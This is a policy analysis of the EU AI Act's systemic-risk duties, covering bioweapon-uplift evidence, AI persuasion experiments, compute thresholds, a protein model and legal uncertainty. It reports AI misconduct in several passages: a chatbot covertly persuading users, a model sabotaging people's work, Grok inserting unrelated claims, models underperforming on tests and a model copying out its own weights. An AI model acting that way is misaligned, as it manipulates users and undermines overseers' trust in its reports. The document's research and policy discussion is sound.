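Researchers have measured how well people answer biology questions, perform separate laboratory tasks and write plans. They have not tested whether someone who gains these skills could complete a whole weapons project, so any claim that they could is an inference. In Active Site's trial, for example, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, never had to obtain materials or set up equipment, and did not combine the tasks into one continuous process.

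The next step is to infer the danger to society from a person's abilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to estimate this link. They predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double, but the same kind of people had made badly wrong forecasts of the trial itself. A fivefold uplift is also well above 2.62, the top of Active Site's plausible range. If the chance of such an outbreak were 1% a year, doubling it would add one percentage point, and the resulting expected loss of life could be enormous or small depending on the pathogen.

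No one knows how many people would attempt an attack if it became easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some real-world evidence. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company described five cases of research that could have aided weapons development. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that the scientists evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, but that Anthropic was uncertain about their aims. The cases are evidence that trained people seek a model's help with sensitive research and conceal what they are doing. They don't establish that anyone wanted a weapon, because a scientist in a blocked country might also conceal ordinary work.

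### "We could not rule it out"

Developers have had to use this evidence to decide how to release their models. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied its safeguards for models with "High capability" in biology and chemistry, but acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic described its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as "a precautionary decision". Bengio and colleagues report that Google DeepMind also added safeguards to a model in 2025, after its tests triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

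Critics can fairly object that OpenAI and Anthropic reported only that they had not ruled out danger. No finite number of tests can prove that a model will never help anyone make a weapon, so a developer could say the same of every capable model. In Active Site's study, novices who used models from the same generation, including Opus 4 and o3, were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices who did not. If regulators treat each company's caution as proof of the risk, and companies cite the regulators' concern as a reason for caution, both can become more worried without any new evidence.

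In September 2026 Anthropic said that its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The 2025 safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, so Anthropic was not conceding that they had been unnecessary. It also said that its current models can do more for skilled users and need stricter protections.

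A developer can also make the opposite mistake. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the model Beam with a rival, Kimi K3, in helping novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. The result was not statistically significant, and one outlier distorted it. The developer nevertheless concluded that neither model offers material uplift. The trial was too small to support that conclusion, and comparing two models doesn't show how much either helps beyond what novices could do with the internet alone. It would have been more accurate to say that the trial could not rule out material uplift.

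The main reply to the critics is that nobody can safely wait for a biological attack to find out whether the risk is real, because the evidence would come too late for the victims and an epidemic may be impossible to contain. Researchers can't run a realistic test either. Bengio and colleagues point out that studying actual weapons development could break national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, and that publishing the results could help attackers.

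This reply justifies using substitutes for the real event, but not ignoring the results. If large trials with current models and trained participants kept finding no uplift, developers should relax their safeguards. Amazon's method addresses the critics' objections better than the 2025 determinations do, because Amazon stated beforehand what result would count as dangerous, and the results for three of the four weapon types fell short of it.

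The Pfizer test requires more than a failure to rule out a risk, and the biological risk has some scientific support. The evidence includes large gains on digital tasks, faster progress through laboratory steps, and specific errors that newer models no longer make. It is enough to justify testing and access controls for the most capable models, but withholding a model from everyone would need stronger evidence of uplift than the published trials provide.

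### Persuasion experiments

Researchers have much more data on harmful manipulation than on weapons, because they can legally try to change thousands of people's minds.

The largest experiment is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). British participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. According to Bengio and colleagues, almost 77,000 people took part and the models shifted opinions by about 12 percentage points. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

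Models can also be more persuasive than ordinary people. In a trivia experiment with 1,242 participants, cited by Bengio and colleagues, models changed people's beliefs about the right answer by 17 points, while human persuaders changed them by 9. Tailoring messages to the individual adds only about three points in some studies and almost nothing in others. Larger models are more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in training computation adds only about 1.8 points.

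A changed opinion does not always lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), discussing a real petition with a model made participants 12.8 points more likely to sign it than people who had discussed a neutral topic. But the versions of the model that changed attitudes most did not reliably get the most signatures. A developer that tests only for changes in opinion could therefore misjudge a model's effect on behaviour.

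None of these results directly measures manipulation. Bengio and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, in which someone uses honest arguments and the other person knowingly accepts them, though they note that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. In one experiment, a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points for at least two months. Most people would call that a benefit, but spreading a conspiracy theory requires much the same ability.

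The Code's definition of harmful manipulation also covers people who make high-stakes decisions, but there is less research on them. Bengio and colleagues cite one experiment in which a model tried to sabotage the work of 108 people handling long, realistic documents for a financial reward. Their error rate rose by 40 percentage points in half an hour. The result is striking, but the participants were study volunteers, without the staff who check a minister's or general's work.

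### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once. A company or an intruder could try the same thing more discreetly. The usual experiments can't show how well that would work, because researchers pay participants to sit through a political argument.

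For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot. After 3,160 American voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

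| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support in a hypothetical vote | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The hidden campaign mostly failed to reach people. Only 3.4% of the conversations in that group mentioned basic income, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations towards the economy. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the argument heard it more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded. People in the hidden-campaign group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

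The comparison somewhat favours open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards, before it could fade. If the effect shrank to 40% of its original size within a month, as in the British experiment, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the effect of the hidden campaign.

The study doesn't show that hidden persuasion is harmless. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained, and a company could train a model to persuade rather than just instruct it to. People might also trust a chatbot more after several years than after four weeks. But the researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, so a campaign about abortion or a presidential candidate would probably have less effect.

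### From opinions to elections

Suppose a fifth of voters in a referendum use a chatbot that secretly favours one side, and support for that side rises by one point among them, the central estimate from the experiment. The overall result would move by 0.2 points, enough to decide only a very close vote. Openly persuasive conversations have a much larger effect, so only about 1% of voters would need to have one to move the result by the same amount. If only 40% of that effect lasted until polling day, about 2.4% of voters would need to have one.

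Getting even that many people into such a conversation may be hard. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms. People who raise politics with a chatbot also tend to be more engaged, and their views are usually harder to change. Rival campaigns can use models too, so some of the effects would cancel out.

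Real-world evidence so far is consistent with this. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies investigating influence operations on their services found little sign that people widely shared the material. Only about 1% of the content that social media platforms flag as misleading is classified as AI-generated, although this figure would exclude AI-generated text that nobody recognised.

Researchers have found that a model can change people's opinions, and sometimes simple actions, once it has their attention. They infer the effect on votes from surveys and small tests. Nobody knows whether years of exposure would gradually change what a society believes or make people distrust information in general, and an eight-week experiment is too short to find out.

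The 2026 field experiment strengthened the case for calling AI-driven election manipulation speculative, while the evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks has grown stronger. The causal path to election manipulation still has too much support to count as pure conjecture, but the evidence justifies less costly precautions than it does for cyber offence, and it suggests different tests. Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, and that outside auditors check whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions become more political over time. A signatory that tested only how persuasive its model can be in a staged debate would learn little about how often people see such content or whether the model's answers are changing.

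## Does the compute threshold pick out dangerous models?

The evidence for the four specified risks varies a great deal, but the law does not use it to decide which providers must take on the systemic-risk duties. The duties apply once a model's training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations, whether or not anyone has shown that the model can do anything dangerous. Critics say this makes the Act's entry test speculative.

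### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Ebers (2024) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The Act claims to follow the rule "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, takes this to mean weighing the harms and benefits of particular uses on good evidence, without singling out a technology. A program that ranks job applicants fits this approach because the regulator knows what it is for. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its risk depends largely on what people build with it.

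Ebers gives three reasons why computation is a poor measure of risk. Risk also depends on a model's design, the quality of its training and the context in which people use it. Smaller models can be as risky as larger ones, and can even outperform them. And the 10^25 threshold was a political compromise, since France and Germany lobbied to keep two start-ups, Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, below it.

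CCIA Europe, the trade association that called the Code disproportionate, supported this research, but the argument also has some official backing. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes the law as regulating AI systems "according to the risks they pose" and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". Capability and risk are different. In the Amazon study of weapons planning, for example, expert-level answers on chemical weapons produced no material uplift.

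The political history suggests that nobody derived the figure from evidence of harm, but more compute could still mean more danger. Speed limits are usually compromises too, and driving faster is still more dangerous. Ebers also says that systemic risk concerns impact and not probability. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(2), which makes probability part of every risk.

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) sets out the case for the threshold before criticising it. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which can do more damage if misused. Compute is also an objective measure that regulators can use early, because training requires "the upfront allocation of compute resources", in the words of a recital quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. A test of hacking ability has to wait until there is a model to test. Fire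 codes similarly require sprinklers in every building above a certain height, without proof that a particular building is likely to burn.

The threshold also creates a presumption rather than a final classification, though a provider can rebut it only "exceptionally". Meyers and colleagues point out that the Commission can add a model to the class more easily than a provider can get one out. They infer that legislators worried more about missing a dangerous model than about catching a harmless one. Their project had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in the answer.

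A rough compute threshold is defensible if a duty to investigate needs less evidence than a ban. The threshold would be easier to defend if crossing it led first to a test that takes little work, rather than to all four duties at once.

### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, produce a prediction, and about four determine how to adjust the parameters.

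The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would take about 6.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations and fall outside the presumption. With this much data, a model reaches the threshold at roughly 107 billion parameters, and there is no reason to think that it suddenly becomes dangerous at that size.

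Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, a few months after the best models had struggled with beginner-level hacking tasks. For cyber offence at least, the threshold therefore seems to catch a model that posed little danger. A defender of the duties could reply that researchers know how weak those models were because they tested them, and that testing is most of what the duties require. This is a fair answer for the first model of a given size, but it gets weaker as more models of that size pass, because each new result is less informative while the test costs about as much as before.

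### How efficiency wears the threshold down

The threshold can also miss models that it ought to catch. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer can match last year's model with a sixth of the computation. After three years the saving is 6 × 6 × 6, or 216-fold, so matching a model that originally took 10^25 operations would take about 4.6 × 10^22. The table compares this with a slower rate:

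| Operations needed to match a 10^25 model | Sixfold gain a year | Threefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The chip that would have needed 317 years for the original training run would need about 18 months for the new one, and a hundred such chips could finish in under a week. The last figure in the sixfold column is also less than half of 10^23, the level at which the Commission's guidelines treat a language model as general-purpose, so a model as capable as the original could fall below both thresholds.

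This calculation assumes that the rate holds for three years and that methods that save computation in very large training runs also work in small ones. It also assumes that the developer has access to those methods, which leading companies often keep secret, and that the gains, which Ho and colleagues estimated from general benchmarks, carry over to dangerous abilities such as hacking. If the true rate were threefold a year, the new model would stay above 10^23 operations but would still need 27 times less computation than the threshold.

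Developers can also save computation through distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one. Meyers and colleagues say that the smaller model is likely to inherit risks from the larger one even if its own training falls below the threshold. They also mention other ways to improve a model without making it much bigger, such as using reinforcement learning to train it to reason or combining several specialised models in one system. A compute threshold also gives companies a reason to arrange their training to stay below it, and some may do so.

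In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that progress in algorithms has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, so this doesn't show that any of them fell below it. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

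Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders keep getting the figure wrong, the measure is objective only for people with access to the company's records, which undermines one of the arguments for the threshold. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asks the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, including how much computation they used. A company just above the threshold might be able to hide that it had crossed it, though one well above couldn't easily do so.

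According to the European Commission, a provider must notify it of a model with high-impact capabilities even if the model is below the compute threshold. But providers have little reason to report such a model, and the Commission can't designate a model it doesn't know about.

The standard for high-impact capabilities leaves another gap, because it rises as the most advanced models improve. Suppose a model can take over a hospital's network in 2026, and a small company cheaply reproduces it in 2029. The company's model would no longer match the best, so it might not count as having high-impact capabilities. Unless hospitals had improved their defences, a criminal could do as much harm with it as with the original in 2026.

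### A protein model outside the definition

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and the model fills in the rest. Biologists can use such tools to develop vaccines and treatments. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that these tools could also help someone develop a biological weapon, and that their providers should have to assess that risk. The two larger versions of ESM3 run on the developer's servers behind safety filters, but anyone can download the smallest.

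The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Qureshi and colleagues based these subjective ratings on the model's documentation and didn't test them by experiment. They acknowledge that their scheme simplifies practical obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection, and they cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world danger. The causal path is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for language models, whose effect on novices researchers have at least measured in a laboratory.

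ESM3 may fall outside the systemic-risk class because only general-purpose models can belong to it. ESM3 performs many tasks, but they all concern proteins, and the Act doesn't say whether that is general enough. Parts of the Act favour including it. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. The annex on designation also gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. But the Commission's guidelines say that a general-purpose model should normally be able to generate language, and they give a model trained specifically to simulate physical systems as an example of one that doesn't qualify. ESM3 generates proteins, so Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present.

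They also write that even the smallest version passes the 10^23 mark, at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, which seems to be a mistake. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21, so the higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The correction widens the gap they describe, because the version anyone can download, which worries them most, probably fails the guidelines' computation test as well as the language test.

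They propose four remedies:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing Act.
- It could revise its guidelines to drop the language requirement or to recognise generality within one field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

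The paper favours designation combined with new guidelines. That would be quick, but the Commission would have to persuade a court that several kinds of protein design count as "a wide range of distinct tasks", and that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Equivalence looks especially hard to prove for the small version of ESM3. An amendment would be slower but much safer legally. Export controls would do nothing about misuse inside the EU.

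Moving the compute threshold would not help with ESM3, however low the new figure was, because the model fails an earlier test.

### Which way should the threshold move?

Almost everyone calls the threshold outdated, but they disagree about whether it is too low or too high. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local firms. Some in industry have proposed 10^26, the figure in California's law. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the current threshold within months. Many of those will be far from the frontier, so there is a good case for raising the threshold if its purpose is to cover only the most advanced models, as Article 3(64) implies.

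Kaplan's statement is a problem for that proposal, because at 10^26 the presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. To catch every model that can do a certain amount of damage, the threshold would instead have to fall each year as training becomes more efficient, and it would soon cover many small developers. A single threshold therefore can't both track the frontier and catch every model that can do that much damage.

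Ebers wants the Commission to base the threshold on real-world evidence and to supplement or replace it with benchmarks. The Act gives the Commission that power, and Meyers and colleagues also ask the Commission to reconsider how much weight computation should carry. Benchmarks are closer to what the law is concerned with, but their results arrive late in development, and some models have underperformed in tests of this kind. Computation is therefore worth keeping as an early warning of which training runs the AI Office should watch. Tests of the finished model are a better basis for deciding whether it stays in the class. Yoshua Bengio has supported a similar approach that combines a revised threshold with a mechanism for rebutting it. Article 52 already contains a narrow mechanism of this kind, and clear benchmarks would give providers a more realistic way to use it.

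The Commission has moved slowly. Under Article 51(3) it must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so without reopening the whole Act. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) published six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. In early December 2026 the threshold still appeared to be 10^25, and the Commission had not publicly designated any model below it.

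## Do the duties leave companies unsure what the law requires?

How clear a law is doesn't depend on how well the danger it addresses has been proven. If a law told employers to keep asbestos dust at an "appropriate" level, they would not know how much was too much, even though asbestos is known to kill. If another law banned phones within three metres of a cot, for fear of an illness that no study had linked to phones, every parent would know what to do. Better evidence about AI cyberattacks therefore cannot resolve one of Meta's complaints about the Code, that the company didn't understand its duties.

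### Carey's argument

In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that scientific uncertainty has made the law uncertain. He says legislators added systemic risk to the AI Act late, after ChatGPT surprised them, and used it as a stand-in for what they did not know about the models' possible effects. The term comes from finance, where it describes one bank's failure spreading to others, as in 2008. In the Act it also covers a model's effects on health, democracy and society as a whole. Economists can study past financial crises, but Carey calls the systemic risks of general-purpose models "speculative, diffuse". He does not conclude that the EU should leave the models unregulated.

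Carey's first objection is that the Act makes the uncertainty permanent. The standard for high-impact capabilities depends on past models, so it has to keep changing. A company can learn how the Commission would change the compute threshold, but not what the threshold will be in three years. Courts and officials must also find experts to tell them what the risks are, and the experts may change their minds. Carey's example is an EU rule on the mesh size of fishing nets, which was based on the scientific view that sparing small fish would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned this, because removing the largest fish leaves the remaining population genetically poorer.

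Carey also objects that the Act lets the companies that create systemic risk define it. Recital 110 gives examples of dangers but imposes no duties, and the articles name no specific dangers, so the binding details come from the developers' own assessments and from a code they helped to negotiate. Carey expects developers to favour risks that engineers can measure over harms to fundamental rights. He was writing about the third draft of the Code, which had moved those harms to a list of optional considerations. The final version requires signatories to at least search for them.

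Carey's last objection concerns the Act's distinction between models and the systems that companies build on them. The systemic-risk duties fall on the model's provider, while a company that builds a system on the model has few duties unless the system counts as high-risk. For example, a start-up that builds a companion chatbot on a very capable model does not have to assess systemic risk if the chatbot is outside the high-risk categories, although any harm would reach people through its product. Carey admits that extending the duties to such companies could overburden small ones.

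The first objection confuses whether the compute threshold identifies dangerous models with whether a company can tell which side of it a model is on. The threshold can be a clear rule even if it measures danger poorly. It is one of the more predictable parts of the law, although Carey says it "provides no certainty". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain in detail what to count. If a developer generates 100 private samples of training data with a model and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. It does not have to count safety tests, or the training of a larger model that it distils into a smaller one. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Companies far from the threshold do not face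 this uncertainty.

The gap between models and systems is smaller than Carey suggests. Under Recital (b) of the Code, signatories should consider the software that others will build around the model, where this is reasonably foreseeable. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The start-up's chatbot could still fall outside the high-risk rules if companionship is not a high-risk use, and those rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. But this is mostly a gap in coverage, because the start-up can find out what its duties are, even if it may have too few.

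### "High-impact" and "significant impact"

The legal definition of systemic risk uses "impact" twice, first for a model's "high-impact capabilities" and then for a "significant impact on the Union market". Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a 2025 paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds the wording ambiguous and repetitive. He argues that it allows two interpretations and makes it hard to determine where a risk comes from and how far it must affect the EU's market.

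Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users gives women slightly worse career advice than men. The total effect could be large, but a much weaker model might give the same advice. The bias could be a systemic risk if wide reach is enough, but the provider can deny that it is one if the risk must come from the abilities of the most advanced models. Karathanasis fears that providers will exploit such openings by conceding that a risk is significant while denying that it is systemic.

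The final Code closes part of this gap. In an appendix, Samwald and colleagues list three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. A risk needs all three to qualify, and the chatbot's bias probably lacks the first. This test is clearer than the Act, though people worried about discrimination may dislike the result. Providers can't use this argument to avoid the four specified risks, which every signatory must assess.

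In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, a Tech Policy Press article, Khutsishvili (2025) argues that the concept of systemic risk was never stable. She says that researchers and policymakers still dispute what it is, and that the Act assumes, without showing, that a model's capabilities cause it. Even the term "general-purpose AI" came from legislators. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used it for something that does not exist yet, a model that could quickly learn to perform well in any task environment. Khutsishvili would prefer provisional categories that regulators revise as knowledge improves.

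Her proposal might produce better law, but it would make companies less certain, because a category they had planned around could change the next year. She complains that the Act fixes its concepts too early, while Carey complains that they keep changing, and legislators can't fully satisfy both. Carey recognises that detailed rules stop regulators from adapting, but that companies can't plan around loose ones.

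### Three open terms

A compliance lawyer has a more practical problem than the meaning of systemic risk. Even when a company knows that the duties apply and which risks to assess, it has to decide how much work is enough and how much danger is too much. The answers depend on three terms:

| Term | Definition in the Code | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "State of the art" | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | Which new methods are at the forefront, and for how long |
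| "Appropriate" | Suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer | When best practice is enough |
| "Acceptable" | None; each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria | How much risk is too much |

Article 55 itself requires tests that reflect the state of the art. The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models currently accept as best, and the state of the art as something beyond that. Once every provider adopts a new testing method, it becomes best practice and is no longer state of the art. A company that keeps using the same tests can therefore fall behind the state of the art.

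Best practice can satisfy the apparently looser word "appropriate", but under Recital (a) appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. In a sample safety framework based on the Code, METR (2025) takes Commitment 1 to mean that developers must meet and exceed best practice. The Code also requires a "high-level description" of a company's processes, and METR had to add a note beginning "We interpret this requirement to include" to explain what it thought that covered. A small developer is unlikely to find the Code easier to interpret.

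The Code's glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether their risks are acceptable, which does not explain what "acceptable" means. A signatory must also judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, but the Code gives no method for adding a risk of cyberattacks to a risk of mass manipulation.

Specialists in this area of law also find parts of the Act ambiguous. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduces the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The commentary therefore identifies where the text is unclear and gives the best arguments on each side. A lawyer can use it to explain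 those arguments to a client, but often not to predict which will win. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer, and it has had little opportunity to do so because the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

### Two careful companies

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each built a model and want to know whether it poses an acceptable risk of cyberattacks. Each company gives its model 100 attempts to take over a simulated company network, and each model succeeds 30 times, so its true success rate is probably between 21% and 40%. The companies agree on these figures, and both follow the Code step by step.

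Alder and Birch first estimate the probability and severity of harm, as Measure 3.4 requires. Alder points out that the simulated network had no defenders. In a real company, a failed attempt could set off an alarm and end the attack, so Alder rates the harm as unlikely but severe. Birch replies that a criminal can attack many companies and needs only one success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. Birch therefore rates the harm as likely and severe.

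Under Measure 4.1, companies must compare the result with tiers they have defined themselves, leaving an "appropriate" safety margin. Alder thinks criminals need reliable tools, so its dangerous tier begins when a model succeeds more than half the time. It lowers the limit to 45% as a safety margin, and its model passes even at the top of the plausible range. Birch sets its limit at 10%, and its model fails.

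Following Measure 4.2, Alder then releases its model to the public, while Birch restricts access to vetted customers, adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. If Alder is too optimistic, criminals gain a useful tool and the company may be fined. Birch may instead be too cautious and lose customers to Alder for no benefit.

The Code does not clearly favour either company. Under Recital (i), signatories should interpret it in light of its aim to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which helps Birch. Under Recital (c), measures should be proportionate to the risk, which Alder could cite to defend a wide release. Another 1,000 attempts would narrow the range around 30%, but the companies would still disagree, because their dispute is about how much risk to tolerate. Letting companies set their own criteria may also make the duties too weak, but here it is a problem even for companies that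 are trying to comply.

There are good reasons not to replace these terms with numbers. The hacking ability of the best models was recently doubling every few months, so a limit written into the Code in July 2025 could have been obsolete within a year. Developers could also have trained their models to stay just below it in the official test. The legal risk from unclear terms is also limited, because the European Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it would be hard to call Alder negligent if its reasoning was careful and well documented. The Commission's guidelines encourage companies to talk to the AI Office informally while training a model. Alder could discuss its 45% limit months before release, although an informal answer would not bind a court.

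### What following the Code proves

Several published accounts make the Code sound more reassuring than it is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signatories benefit from a "presumption of conformity", which normally means that the authorities treat a company as complying unless there is evidence to the contrary. Gardhouse and colleagues also mention such a presumption, and the law firm RPC writes in *Navigating the AI Act* (2025) that providers who sign and follow the Code "will be deemed to comply" with the Act.

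All three are mistaken. Article 55 lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but it grants a presumption of conformity only to providers that follow the standard. The Code says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The European Commission draws the same distinction between codes and standards in its guidelines. Other legal commentary describes the text correctly, including *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

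Signing still has practical value. The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and it would find it awkward to punish a company for following a Code it had already assessed as adequate. But this protection is weakest where the Code is vague. The AI Office could say that Alder's 45% limit was not an "appropriate" criterion, and therefore that Alder had not followed the Code, without having to argue that the Code itself was inadequate.

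The Act is also ambiguous about the Code's status. In the version amended in July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, Article 55 requires providers that follow neither an "approved" code nor a harmonised standard to show compliance by other adequate means. Under Article 56, the Commission can "approve" a code through an implementing act, a formal legal step that gives the code "general validity" across the EU. On a strict reading, a code that the authorities have only assessed as adequate isn't approved, so a signatory would also have to show compliance by other means.

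The guidelines take the more sensible view that a code is enough to show compliance once the AI Office and the board of member states' representatives have assessed it as adequate. The strict reading, that this assessment is not enough, would make signing a code almost pointless and fits badly with the part of Article 55 that lets providers rely on codes.

### The position of companies that refuse to sign

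Defenders of the duties reply that a company that complains of legal uncertainty but refuses to sign the Code of Practice has rejected the remedy. They can cite the Commission's guidelines and its promise, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), that the Code will bring "increased legal certainty".

The guidelines help both signatories and non-signatories, but mostly in working out who has duties. For example, they explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. On the duties themselves, the Commission says that for models a "serious incident" also includes a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage. But the guidelines leave the detailed measures to the Code, so Alder could not use them to work out what risk is acceptable. They also don't bind providers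 or the Court, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

The Code goes further into the duties, but only for companies that rely on it:

| Question | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks must it assess? | Four specified risks, plus those it finds in a structured search | Its own selection, which it must defend |
| How soon must it report a serious incident? | Within 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay" |
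| How much risk is acceptable? | Its own criteria, which it must justify | Its own criteria, which it must justify |
| Does the law presume that it complies? | No | No |

The European Commission also expects a provider that hasn't signed the Code to report its measures to the AI Office and show how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. The provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. The European think tank interface concludes that the Code is most likely the practical route for most providers.

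The gap analysis, in which a company compares its own measures with the Code, gives some support to people who doubt that signing is really voluntary. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that two lawyers at William Fry, Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, raised this doubt within days of the Code's publication. The AI Office reportedly expects non-signatories to comply with the Code's chapters "another way". The guidelines are milder because they offer the gap analysis only as an example, but it is their only example, so a cautious company would probably prepare one. It would then be measuring itself against a document it had rejected, without the benefits of signing. The Commission could also give the Code general validity, and Article 56 doesn't explain what that would mean for a company that never signed.

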